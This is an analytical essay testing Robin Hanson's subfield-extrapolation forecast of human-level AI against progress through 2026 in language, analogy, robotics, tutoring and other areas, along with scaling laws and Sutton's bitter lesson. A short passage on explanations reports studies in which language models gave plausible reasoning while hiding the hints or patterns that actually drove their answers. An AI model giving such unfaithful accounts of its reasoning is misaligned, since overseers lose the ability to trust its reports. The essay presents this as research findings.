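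In the podcast with the Future of Life Institute, he also cited the history of computing. Hardware had improved fairly steadily for seventy years, and particular algorithms had improved at a similar rate. Most of the gains were useful only in narrow areas. A small share of them, such as better ways to sort a list, helped almost everywhere.

The citation evidence is weaker than the rest. Hanson noted that citations have the same distribution in mathematics as in other fields, even though a few core results in mathematics seem enormously powerful. He took this to mean that progress in mathematics is no lumpier than elsewhere. But if the distribution is the same in every field, it may reflect how academics cite one another more than how discoveries happen. The locomotives are better evidence because someone measured what the machines could do.

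Hanson expected intelligence, too, to consist mostly of specific tools. To explain why, he compared the brain to a program with 100,000 lines of code that spends 90 percent of its time on 100 of them. In a brain, where everything runs at once, those 100 lines would take up 90 percent of the volume, so a scientist could understand nearly all of the brain by volume and still not know how most of its code works. The remaining lines handle situations that are rare, but the animal needs them when they arise. For the same reason, he did not think a few bee-like tasks were a good test of whether AI had reached the level of a bee. He wanted to see an artificial bee survive in a hive, or at least in a good simulation of one, with parasites and predators.

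This is why Hanson trusted researchers with long experience to judge the distance. People in the 1960s thought a machine that could play chess could do anything. Someone who has worked on many kinds of AI problems can look at AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, and list the simplifications that made Go easier than most things people do. Hanson said he would be very surprised to meet anyone with broad experience who thought one more advance would be enough.

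He did accept that AlphaGo departed from perfectly smooth progress, but he thought the jump was in line with those of the previous seventy years. He also recalled a blog post which found that AlphaGo was ahead of the trend by date but on trend after accounting for computing power. This supports his case against sudden jumps but weakens his extrapolation. If performance depends on computing power rather than time, twenty years of past progress is a reliable guide only if computing power keeps growing at its old pace.

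A larger gap in the argument is that Hanson's evidence is mostly about whether progress is smooth, and smooth progress can be very fast. In the two-part model, the general method grows by the same 74 percent every year, before and after the survey, yet the subfield reaches human level about 370 years ahead of the straight-line forecast. Data on locomotives and citations can't rule that out. Hanson's forecast therefore depends much more on his claim that general tools contribute little than on his claim that progress comes in small steps.

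### What would have changed his mind

When the interviewers asked what evidence would change his view, Hanson said the most obvious would be "actual big lumpy, lumpy innovations" that greatly improved a system's performance. As an AI researcher he had read many papers that credited a system's success to its architecture, or overall design, but he suspected that the good systems were good mainly because somebody had put a lot of work into them. To look for such innovations, he proposed that researchers build systems with different architectures, vary the effort put into each, and measure how much of the difference in performance came from the design. An architecture that makes a system 10 percent better is worth having but won't affect the date much, while one that makes it 100 times better could suddenly put one team far ahead of the others.

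He would also take notice if biologists found a major difference in architecture between human brains and those of other primates. He also wanted someone to keep tracking how automated each job in the United States was. He had studied ratings for about 800 kinds of job over twenty years. Some 25 fairly mundane characteristics of a job predicted half of the variation in how automated it was, and this had hardly changed. A departure from the trend would show that something new was happening.

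Hanson also thought investors would notice if AI were about to bring great change. He said on the Future of Life Institute's podcast that their expectations should raise the prices of suitable computers and of the companies likely to own the software, along with the wages of people with the right skills. His interviewer objected that much of this was already happening. Hanson replied that it should be compared with earlier booms, and that technology shares had moved less in the previous ten years than during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s. He believed the AI boom then under way was probably past its peak.

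Hanson deserves credit for making these tests specific, but several would give a forecaster very little warning. Job automation measures AI only after businesses have adopted it. The architecture experiment tests whether a single design beats its rivals, so it could miss a general method that improves mainly from more data and computing power.

### Yudkowsky's case for general algorithms

Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued about this since 2008, when they shared a blog. Yudkowsky's argument, which became known as "Foom", was that an AI able to improve itself might become enormously powerful very quickly and in one place. Hanson gave that scenario a low but nonzero probability. Their underlying disagreement was about what makes a mind capable. Yudkowsky expected a few deep improvements in general algorithms to increase capability in almost every area at once. Hanson expected capability to build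 up piece by piece, through specialised tools and knowledge that many separate organisations would develop and trade.

Yudkowsky's main example was the human brain. People and chimpanzees have rather similar brains and are separated by only a few million years of evolution, yet people build cities and go to the Moon. Evolution never selected our ancestors for rocket engineering, so whatever changed in the human brain must have been general enough to help with problems they never faced.

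Hanson agrees that something important happened, but in the AI Impacts interview he said that the ability to accumulate culture set humans apart. An individual who grew up without culture would not be much more capable than a chimpanzee. To copy a neighbour, an animal has to observe closely, map the other's movements onto its own body and control its muscles precisely. Chimpanzees are not quite good enough at this. Humans passed this threshold through modest improvements, without a new brain architecture, and then spent a very long time accumulating useful knowledge.

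Hanson's account of human history may well be right, but it gives little support to a forecast made by extrapolating subfields. In that account, a few modest changes passed a threshold, and their effects eventually reached every area of human activity. An observer who had measured apes' progress in toolmaking, communication and food gathering separately would not have predicted this. The comparison does support Hanson on speed, since culture took many thousands of years to have large effects. However, a machine that can learn from what people have already written down can avoid that delay.

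The argument came up again in October 2017, when DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero. Earlier versions of AlphaGo had begun by studying games between human experts. AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules, played against itself, and within days was stronger than the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Its design was also simpler, with one neural network instead of two. Yudkowsky thought this favoured his side of the debate, because DeepMind had discarded many centuries of human knowledge of Go and ended up with a better player.

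AlphaGo Zero is good evidence against Hanson's position on the value of accumulated specialist knowledge, but weaker evidence that a single method will work across most subfields. Go has exact rules, a clear winner and a board that a computer can simulate perfectly, so a program can easily play millions of practice games. A robot learning to pick up unfamiliar objects has none of these advantages, and Hanson expected experienced researchers to list differences of this kind.

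Someone can doubt that one AI will suddenly outgrow the rest of the world and still expect general methods to overtake specialised ones. Either development would make the subfield forecast fail. Hanson spent much of his effort arguing against the first, more dramatic claim, but the second also threatened his dates.

### Growing resources and diminishing returns

In the dispute over *The Age of Em*, Alexander objected that the resources going into AI research grow over time, so the next twenty years should bring more progress than the last twenty. Hanson replied that twice as many people and computers produce less than twice as much progress, because researchers pick the easiest problems first.

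Hanson's reply justifies the straight-line extrapolation if returns diminish at the right rate, such that every doubling of resources produces the same amount of progress. If resources then double at regular intervals, progress is steady, and a researcher looking back over twenty years will see no acceleration even though the field has grown enormously. This fits what several of Hanson's respondents told him.

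But then the line continues only as long as resources keep doubling. Suppose computing power grew a thousandfold during the twenty years in which the field covered 5 percent of the distance. The other 95 percent would require nineteen more thousandfold increases, or a factor of 10^57. Physical limits would stop this growth long before AI reached human level. If growth stopped and returns kept diminishing as Hanson said, progress would fall below the straight line and human-level AI would take even longer than 380 years. It is more natural to suspect that something is wrong with the 5 percent figure, and that later increases in computing would produce much more progress than the early ones.

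Hanson's calculation assumes both that returns diminish and that resources keep growing at their historical rate for centuries. If resources grow faster, progress speeds up even with diminishing returns. Suppose investors become excited about AI and the next thousandfold increase in resources takes five years instead of twenty. Each increase still produces only 5 points, but the points arrive four times as fast, and if that pace continued, the wait would drop from 380 years to 95.

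Hanson himself told the Future of Life Institute that cheaper hardware probably explains why algorithms have improved about as fast as computers. Many algorithms need a large minimum amount of computation and are not worth trying on a small machine, so researchers don't discover that they work until computers become cheap enough. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the number of years a field has been working a poor measure of how far it has to go, because researchers can spend two decades on small machines and learn very little about methods that need big ones.

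### Hanson's later views

Hanson still expects human-level AI to take a long time, but now mainly for a different reason. In *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, he argues that population size limits the rate of innovation. He expects the world's population to peak in about thirty years and then decline because of falling fertility. The economy would shrink with it, and innovation would "grind to a halt" until fertility recovered, plausibly many centuries later. Human-level AI could prevent this if it arrived in time and was cheap enough, since machines could then replace the missing people.

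Hanson does not think that is the most likely outcome. In *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It*, he wrote that his default picture of the future used to be a rapidly growing world economy but now includes several centuries of economic decline, with a pause in innovation starting in about forty years. During the decline, insular groups with many children, such as the Amish, would gradually replace the present population. He gives human-level AI only an "off chance" of arriving first.

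Hanson's most recent statement appears to be a podcast interview, Info-Tech Research Group's *AI Is Probably the End of Humanity (and Why That's OK)*, recorded about ten years after *The Age of Em*. He said that in the last few years he had come to fear, and perhaps expect, that the future he described in that book would arrive later than he had hoped. He still saw a substantial chance that brain emulations would be the first human-level AI. He blamed the delay on what he considers a breakdown in cultural evolution. A few centuries ago the world had hundreds of thousands of small peasant cultures, and those with harmful habits died out. Today it has a few very large ones, so there are far fewer to select from, and a harmful change such as very low fertility can spread almost everywhere.

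The new argument no longer assumes that progress will continue at a constant rate, but it still depends on the old estimate of how fast AI is moving. At the rate Hanson originally reported, 5 to 10 percent of the distance to human level every twenty years, a typical subfield would advance only 10 to 20 percentage points in another forty years, and most of the work would remain when the pause began. If general methods can cover the rest of the distance in a decade or two, AI will reach human level before the population starts to fall.

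## What happened in the subfields that were surveyed

At the steady pace Hanson assumed, Cardie's 2013 estimate that language research had come 20 percent of the way to human-level ability would have grown to 33 percent by 2026. Mitchell's estimate for analogical reasoning would have grown from 5 percent to 8.5 percent, and Dollar's for robotic grasping would still be under 2 percent. Nobody can measure these fractions directly, but a subfield that now matches people on tests its own researchers respected has gone well beyond any of them.

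Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, quickly checked Hanson's list in the comments on Jotto999's forum post *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (20 May 2022). He gave OpenAI's then-current model ten puzzles of the kind Mitchell had studied, and it solved nine. He thought language had advanced by much more than another 20 points since 2013, and that it would be very hard to argue that grasping had advanced by less than 10. He suspected any reasonable measure of computer-assisted training would show far more than 5. He skipped knowledge representation because he didn't know what progress in it would mean. Overall, he called the method's predictions terrible.

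Apart from the ten puzzles, these were impressions, though not purely hindsight, since Christiano had written about five years earlier that he didn't find Hanson's numbers informative. Still, another commenter, Zack M. Davis, warned in the same discussion that judging afterwards whose views events had supported is too subjective to count as a forecasting record. A fairer check uses tests that specialists took seriously before any program passed them, though not every subfield has such tests.

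### Language

Hanson's rule requires judging progress in language processing by what researchers were trying to do in the early 1990s, when translation, question answering and summarising were separate problems. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes how separate research communities used to build their own systems for each task. Many of these were pipelines, in which one program split the text into words, another worked out the grammar and a third decided which phrases referred to the same thing. By 2021, researchers usually took a single large model already trained on a huge amount of text and adapted it to each task with a fairly small set of labelled examples.

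After OpenAI released GPT-3 in June 2020, researchers no longer even had to adapt a model for many tasks. Nazneen Rajani, then a young language researcher, told Quanta Magazine (2025) that three or four lines of ordinary language were enough to teach it something completely new. Christopher Callison-Burch, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, tried it on the subjects of his recent students' dissertations and thought he could reproduce in a month what had taken a student five years. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI recalled that when ChatGPT followed in November 2022, many of the problems researchers were working on "just disappeared" in a day. A week later, people at a leading conference were asking whether that conference would be the last.

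Quanta Magazine interviewed 19 current and former language researchers, and their memories of the years before GPT-3 are more useful for judging Hanson's method. In 2017, researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the neural network design that GPT-3 and similar models use. Ellie Pavlick of Brown University heard one of its inventors stress how little the design relied on knowledge of language, and the audience's main reaction was that it was "just hacks". Thomas McCoy's research team decided that transformers were a passing fad. Ray Mooney of the University of Texas still thinks the transformer is the wrong model of how people process language, but says he hadn't realised what it could do with enough data.

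Google's BERT, a transformer released in 2018, then broke records on many language tests. Sam Bowman checked the results that teams submitted to one leaderboard and noticed that more and more of the gains came from scaling up old or simple ideas. He says people still generally assumed that transformers wouldn't get much better than BERT without new breakthroughs.

By 2019 language researchers could all see the general method, but many expected its progress to level off. This differs from the mistake in the two-part model described earlier, where specialists overlook a general method because its contribution is still tiny. The method also came partly from within the subfield, since language researchers helped to invent it. But the companies scaling it up had few ties to academic language research, and Bowman says academics saw them as outsiders and didn't talk to them much.

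Other accounts also describe an upheaval. Saphra, Fleisig and colleagues (2024), in *First Tragedy, then Parse*, wrote that many language researchers were going through an existential crisis. Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues, in *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*, interviewed 26 researchers, who said that some changes had no historical parallel and others repeated old cycles. *Has It All Been Solved?* (2023) complains that DARPA, the US defence research agency, listed "Large Language Models" beside computer vision and machine learning in a call for experts but left out natural language processing. The paper then describes 14 research topics that large models had left open.

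People who lived through an upheaval may exaggerate it, so the results of WMT, a machine translation (MT) contest that researchers have held every year since 2006, are better evidence. The organisers called their 2023 report *LLMs Are Here but Not Quite There Yet* and the next one *The LLM Era Is Here but MT Is Not Solved Yet* (LLMs are large language models).

In 2025 the organisers chose texts that are hard for machines to translate. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, report that Google's general model Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the other systems in 14 language pairs. Human translations reached the top group in only 6 of 15 pairs. This doesn't show that Gemini is better than the best translators, because the quality of the human translations depended on who wrote them. The leading systems still had trouble with non-standard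 writing, specialist terms and, in some languages, grammatical gender.

Professional annotators judged these results. Shy-hunyuan-MT, the strongest entry in the category that limited what teams could use, came first in the automatic ranking for all but one language pair, but the annotators rated it considerably lower than the best systems.

Translation specialists now mostly work with general models. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes a university team's entry in all 23 translation directions of the 2026 contest. The team had language models produce a series of candidate translations, each meant to refine the last, and then had models compare the candidates in pairs and vote for the best.

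Specialised systems can still compete, especially on cost. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report by Tencent's Hunyuan team, describes a translation model that uses only 3 billion of its parameters at a time. It averaged 88.5 out of 100 across four sets of tests, just ahead of the best general model that answered without reasoning first (88.0) and far ahead of Microsoft's translation service (71.1). Only the strongest general models beat it, and they reasoned before answering. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol, for example, scored 92.1. Two AI judges gave all these scores. One was a DeepSeek model that also came top, with 94.1, when its reasoning was switched on, so the exact order at the top is not very reliable. Hy-MT3 is itself a language model, so its success is better evidence that specialists have adopted the general method than that an older approach remains competitive.

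Machine translation must have covered more than a third of the distance to human level, because its best program often ranks above a human translator. Kautz's answer of 10 percent in 2016 implied only 15 percent by now. Programs still make mistakes, though. When Tencent's team examined 5,000 everyday translations by the previous version of its model, 56 percent contained at least one inaccuracy. The new version reduced the share with mistranslations by 43 percent.

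### Knowledge representation

Shanahan gave his answer of 10 percent in 2012. That year, at a conference on knowledge representation, Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern presented the Winograd schema challenge, a test of everyday knowledge. Each problem contains an ambiguous pronoun. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", "it" means the trophy, but if "big" becomes "small", "it" means the suitcase. Grammar doesn't determine which is meant, so the reader has to know how objects fit into containers.

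According to *WinoGrande* (2019), experts wrote the 273 problems in the Winograd Schema Challenge so that programs relying on statistical associations between words would fail. By 2019, neural language models were getting about 90 percent right. *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (2020) explains that the best of them were large pretrained models, such as BERT, trained further on similar problems, and that the challenge's creators had not anticipated that such models could find such subtle patterns in text. Two of those creators, Davis and Morgenstern, later co-wrote *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022).

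The result is weaker evidence of common sense than it looks. The WinoGrande team built a harder set of 44,000 problems of the same kind. The best programs scored 59 to 79 percent, depending on how much training data they had, while people scored 94 percent. Some of the earlier success probably came from accidental clues in the wording. The 2020 review likewise concluded that the winning systems could resolve pronouns in short passages but hadn't shown common sense or a broader understanding of language. Yejin Choi, who helped create WinoGrande, later told Quanta Magazine that GPT-2's common-sense knowledge had been near zero and that GPT-3's was about two-thirds good. She found the improvement exciting but said GPT-3 was "still broken".

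Hand-built stores of knowledge, the subfield's main product, contributed little to this progress. In the debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson predicted that AI able to use CYC, an enormous collection of everyday facts written in logical form, would be feasible well before AI able to use ordinary human writing. Zack M. Davis pointed out in a comment on Jotto999's post that the order was reversed with large language models, which could use ordinary writing first.

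The subfield also aimed to make knowledge easy to inspect, and neural networks have not achieved this. A person can read the entries in a logical database and trace a conclusion back to the facts behind it much more easily than with a neural network. But Hanson asked about the distance to human ability, and people's everyday knowledge isn't stored in a form anyone can inspect either.

### Analogical reasoning

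Mitchell's own early work supplies a test of analogical reasoning. Douglas Hofstadter proposed letter-string problems as a simplified setting for studying analogy, and Mitchell worked with him on computer models that solved them. In a typical problem, abcd changes to abce, and the solver has to decide what ijkl should change to. No answer is strictly correct, but most people say ijkm, because they see the change as replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. Harder versions might double every letter, reverse the order or insert irrelevant letters.

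In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu gave such problems to GPT-3 and to 57 undergraduates. GPT-3 had no special training for them, yet it did better than the average student on most types of problem. It also matched or beat people on several other kinds of analogy, and the researchers concluded that an ability to reason by analogy had emerged in it.

Mitchell was not convinced, because the ordinary alphabet occurs so often in training text that GPT-3 might have been relying on familiar sequences. For *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Lewis and Mitchell wrote new problems with up to 20 letters of the alphabet out of place, or with symbols instead of letters. They checked that GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could generally name the next and previous letter in each new alphabet. On simple problems, people were about as accurate as with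 the normal alphabet, while the models were much less accurate. On more complex problems, people and models both did badly even with the normal alphabet. An earlier experiment in *Response* (2023) had found the same contrast between people and GPT-3.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) that the problems with altered alphabets also required careful counting, which GPT-4 did poorly. When they let GPT-4 run code to count, it solved the problems about as well as people did. Whether this answers Mitchell depends on how much outside help a reasoner should be allowed.

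Newer models have made that dispute less important. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, gave five models 1,200 problems each in a scrambled alphabet. Half the problems used letters that were next to each other in the new order, and the rest used letters two places apart.

| Solver | Adjacent letters | Letters two places apart |
|---|---|---|
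| GPT-5.4 (high reasoning effort) | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |
| People, from an earlier study | Not reported | 51.5% |

Four of the five models beat the earlier human result, and GPT-5.4 made hardly any mistakes. Long and colleagues tested only one scrambled alphabet and six types of change, and they don't take success on these problems as proof of general reasoning. The wide spread in results also shows that not all recent language models have this ability. GLM-5.3's accuracy halved when the letters moved one place further apart, and Mitchell had found the same kind of fragility in the earlier GPT models.

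The ARC-AGI puzzles, devised by François Chollet, test a similar skill with coloured grids. The solver has to work out a rule from a few examples and apply it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning system in that year's contest on ARC-AGI-2, the second version of the test, scored 91.25 percent on hidden puzzles. The previous year's winner had scored 24.03 percent. Yi-Chia Chen built the 2026 winner, which had to run offline, so this advance was not due only to the big general models.

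In ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, an AI system has to explore small games without being told the rules or the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7 percent in the standard test set-up. It scored 99.9 percent with a different set-up, called a provider adapter, according to EconoTimes (2026). OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes a similar jump with an earlier model to letting that model keep its earlier reasoning during a game and condense it when it grew too long. The lower score is probably a fair measure of how the model performs in an unhelpful set-up, but even that score is hard to reconcile with a field 8.5 percent of the way to human level.

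Mitchell may well have meant much more by analogy than problems with letters and grids, such as the way a lawyer finds a precedent, but no test of that kind of analogy is as well established. The best programs now do better than most people on the problems the subfield had chosen by 1992.

### Constraint satisfaction

According to Faltings and Kautz, constraint satisfaction had already passed human level when Hanson asked. The subfield's own specialised programs achieved this without language models, and nothing has reversed it since.

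Rossi's 10 percent for constraint reasoning can't be checked without knowing which skill it referred to.

### Computer-assisted training

Hall's answer of under 1 percent implies that computer-assisted training would still be less than 2 percent of the way to human level in 2026. The natural standard is a good human tutor, but few trials compare AI with one.

*AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin et al., 2025) came closer than most. The researchers randomly assigned 194 Harvard physics students to learn a topic either with an AI tutor at home or in a well-taught class, then swapped the groups for a second topic. Students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, in less time. The tutor ran on GPT-4, but the researchers had written their knowledge of teaching into its instructions and given it worked solutions to prevent mistakes. The general model and the specialists'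 methods both contributed to the result, and the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues studied almost a thousand Turkish secondary school students practising mathematics, some with access to GPT-4. Students with an ordinary chatbot solved 48 percent more practice problems correctly than those without one, but scored 17 percent worse in an exam taken without it. A version that gave hints designed by teachers improved practice scores by 127 percent and largely avoided the harm, but it did not clearly improve exam results.

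Together the two experiments suggest that students learn more when AI guides them than when it does the work for them, but the carefully designed tutor clearly improved results in only one. Hall's number looks much too low as a measure of what a program can now do in a lesson, since a chatbot can answer almost any question a student asks. Nobody can yet give a reliable figure for how much students learn from AI compared with human teaching.

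### Explanations people can understand

Husfeldt's answer in 2017 was under 0.5 percent, the lowest on the list. Whether it has failed depends on what an explanation is for.

Programs can write fluent papers. Quanta Magazine reports that a student showed Christiane Fellbaum, a linguist at Princeton, a paper that carried her name but had been written by ChatGPT, and asked her about it. She leafed through it and saw nothing wrong. This kind of fluency was what computers most obviously lacked in 2017, and a general model has since supplied it.

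A faithful explanation must also describe what actually led the program to its answer, and a fluent account can leave that out. Turpin and colleagues showed this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) by giving models multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always A. The models then picked A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and gave plausible reasons that almost never mentioned the pattern. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues slipped hints into questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning only 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek's R1 only 39 percent.

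People set a fairly low standard for explaining their own decisions. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), a well-known review by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, describes experiments in which people confidently gave reasons for their choices that had little to do with what had influenced them. A program could therefore explain itself as well as people do and still be untrustworthy. If Husfeldt meant an explanation that an engineer or a court could rely on, human level is probably the wrong target, and knowing what fraction of the distance to it has been covered is of little use to a forecaster.

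### Grasping and other robotics

Robotics is the strongest case for Hanson's approach. A language model can learn from existing text, but robot makers had no comparable stock of recorded movements and touch, so they have had to collect much of their data on real machines or simulate it.

Dollar's figure for grasping was under 1 percent in 2014, although he had noticed acceleration. A common test in the subfield is to empty a bin of jumbled objects the robot has never seen. *Learning ambidextrous robot grasping policies* (Mahler and colleagues, 2019) reported a system that did this with more than 95 percent reliability, at over 300 picks an hour, using a suction cup and a two-fingered gripper. Specialists in grasping built the system and trained it on millions of simulated images of grasps, though they used the same kind of neural networks that were transforming the rest of AI.

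Picking an object up is only a small part of what hands do. Grasping research also covers turning an object between the fingers, using tools and handling things that bend or break, and the bin test doesn't measure these. A specialist could therefore accept the 2019 result and still say the field had far to go.

General robot models appeared soon afterwards. They start from a model that has learned from images and text, then learn to control a robot from recordings of many robots doing many tasks. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence reported that its π0.5 model could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data, but that the model often made mistakes in deciding what to do next and in carrying it out. In November 2025 a later model, π*0.6, made espresso, assembled boxes and folded laundry much more reliably after practising each task on real robots and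 learning from people's corrections. By comparison, most people could learn to fold a box after watching someone do it once or twice.

Legault's estimate of 5 percent for robotics in 2016 implies 7.5 percent by 2026. A robot that can tidy an unfamiliar kitchen, with mistakes, may be further along than that, and Christiano would surely say it is. But the broader forecast, that robots would remain well short of people, held at least through 2025. Forecasters still treat physical work separately, and the Forecasting Research Institute left mainly physical jobs out of its 2026 question.

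### Hits and misses

An answer is a miss in the table if the subfield is now clearly far ahead of the straight line on a test its own researchers took seriously. The clear misses all concern text, symbols or pictures of abstract patterns. These are easy for programs to practise on and for researchers to score, which both sped up progress and made it easier to detect. Teaching or explanation could have progressed just as much without anyone being able to prove it.

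| Subfield | Original answer | Straight line to 2026 | Main source of the advance | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 20% (2013), 10% (2016) | 33%, 15% | General models | Miss |
| Knowledge representation | 10% (2012) | 17% | General models | Miss, though the test proved easier than intended |
| Analogical reasoning | 5% (2012) | 8.5% | General models, and contest entries on grid puzzles | Miss |
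| Constraint satisfaction | Past human level (2013, 2016) | Past human level | The subfield's own programs | Hit, but it required no forecast |
| Robotics | 5% (2016) | 7.5% | General robot models, with practice on each task | Partial hit: still short of people in 2025, though the rate may be too low |
| Robotic grasping | Under 1% (2014) | Under 2% | Specialists using neural networks | Partial hit: the rate is too low for picking things up, but may be right for the rest |
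| Computer-assisted training | Under 1% (2013) | Under 2% | General models with teaching methods added | Cannot be judged: too few good trials |
| Explanations people can understand | Under 0.5% (2017) | Under 1% | General models, for fluency | Miss for fluency; cannot be judged for faithfulness |
| Constraint reasoning | 10% (2015) | 16% | Unclear | Cannot be judged: unclear what human level means |
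| Early vision in humans | 5% (2014) | 8% | Unclear | Cannot be judged: probably about understanding people, not building machines |
| Probability-related AI, big data analysis | 5–10% (2012), 5% (2015) | 8.5–17%, 8% | Unclear | Cannot be judged: no agreed human level |

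## Evidence that one method raised many abilities at once

In most of the subfields where Hanson's forecast clearly failed, general models had overtaken the specialists' own programs. This fits the two-part model described earlier, in which a method from outside a subfield produces almost all the progress. It doesn't prove that a single method was responsible, because the companies that build general models also spend heavily on improving them at particular tasks. A general model's abilities might therefore come from many specialised efforts.

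### How predicting text teaches other tasks

A language model's training starts with pretraining, in which the model predicts each next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous amount of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the correct tokens slightly more probable. Nobody labels the passages by subject, such as law or chemistry.

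*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" to explain how researchers measure the error. Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate". Researchers take the negative natural logarithm of that probability, do the same for every other token in a test text, and average the results to get the loss, or log-perplexity. A probability of 10 percent contributes 2.30 and one of 50 percent contributes 0.69, so a lower loss means better predictions.

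Learning to predict text can improve a model's other abilities. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, explains that internet text records the results of people arguing, calculating and recalling facts, so a model that predicts the text better also gets better at imitating the results of that thinking. Predicting the end of "The capital of Peru is" requires some knowledge of geography, and predicting the last line of a worked sum is easier for a model that can add. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes the techniques of modern AI as mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from training one predictor on a very large body of text.

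In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues trained models of many sizes and found that the loss falls in a regular way as computation increases. Their formula is a power law:

*L*(*C*) = (*C*₀/*C*)^0.05

*L* is the loss, *C* is the amount of computation used in training, and *C*₀ is a constant fitted to the results. Ten times as much computation multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, a reduction of 11 percent. Halving the loss takes 2^20 times as much computation, or about a million times. They found similar laws for the size of the model and the amount of text. Later versions, including one in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024), add a constant for the error that no amount of computation can remove, since nobody can predict exactly what a person will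 write next.

Ten times the computation reduces the loss by only 11 percent, so progress was rapid only because computation grew so fast. According to Kearns, the computation used to train language models grew tenfold about every five years before 2017 and about every 1.2 years afterwards. Four tenfold increases, which reduce the loss by 37 percent, would take twenty years at the old pace but take less than five at the new one. This is only an illustration, since Kaplan and colleagues fitted the exponent to transformers, which didn't exist before 2017. Hanson's straight line, which measured progress in years, left out this kind of speed-up.

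A few months after the scaling-law paper, Brown, Mann and colleagues described GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). They trained eight models, from 125 million parameters up to GPT-3's 175 billion, on the same mixture of text. In few-shot learning, a person writes out worked examples of a task, typically ten to a hundred, and the model continues the text. The model gets no further training for the task, so its parameters don't change.

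GPT-3 could add two-digit numbers almost perfectly and three-digit numbers about 80 percent of the time. The next largest model, with 13 billion parameters, managed two-digit addition and subtraction only about half the time. Nobody had trained either model separately for arithmetic. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for 2,000 of their three-digit addition problems and found only 17, so GPT-3 had not simply memorised the answers. Average performance across 42 tests also rose with model size.

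The eight models were trained with the same objective on the same text and differed mainly in size, so comparing them was close to a controlled experiment. The comparison is strong evidence that scaling up one method can improve many abilities, though not all of them equally. GPT-3 did no better than chance at deciding whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences.

### Sutton's bitter lesson

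Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, had already made a more general claim in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argues that in seventy years of AI research, general methods that take advantage of growing computing power have beaten methods built on human knowledge "by a large margin". His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each, researchers built what they knew about the problem into their programs. This was satisfying and helped at first, but progress eventually levelled off, and others then did better by using search or learning with much more computing power.

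This is almost the opposite of Hanson's view that most of the value in a toolkit lies in its specific tools. The roboticist Rodney Brooks rejected Sutton's account within days, in *A Better Lesson* (2019), arguing that people still put a lot of their own knowledge into the winning systems. For instance, the designers of image-recognition networks built in the assumption that an object looks the same wherever it appears in a picture. Brooks is right that general methods contain human ideas, but this assumption helps with recognising cats, tumours and road signs, so a network that uses it is still much more general than a program written to recognise only one of them.

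Sutton chose four cases that fit his argument, and the essay gives no way to predict when a general method will overtake a specialised one. It would still have been useful to a forecaster in 2012, had it existed then, because it suggests asking which methods keep improving with more computation and how fast computation is growing, instead of how far each group of specialists has come.

### Whether abilities rise together

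If one method improves many abilities, a model that does well on one test should usually do well on others. Several groups have checked this by making a table with a row for each model and a column for each test. They then apply factor analysis or a related technique, principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for the most variation between models. If this sum, called the first component, explains 80 percent of the variation, one number per model is enough to reproduce most of the table. With eight unrelated tests and many models, the first component would explain only a little over an eighth of the variation.

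Ruan and colleagues used 77 models from 21 families, each a set of models of different sizes from one developer. Their eight tests covered general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and understanding of several languages. The first component was roughly an average of all eight, while the next two emphasised reasoning and programming. Ilić and Gignac had already done a larger analysis in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023). Burnell and colleagues had too, in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), and they looked for several factors from the start. More recent analyses include Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026).

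| Analysis | Models | Tests | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | Nearly 80% by one component, about 97% by three |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | About 66% by one factor |
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 82% by three factors |
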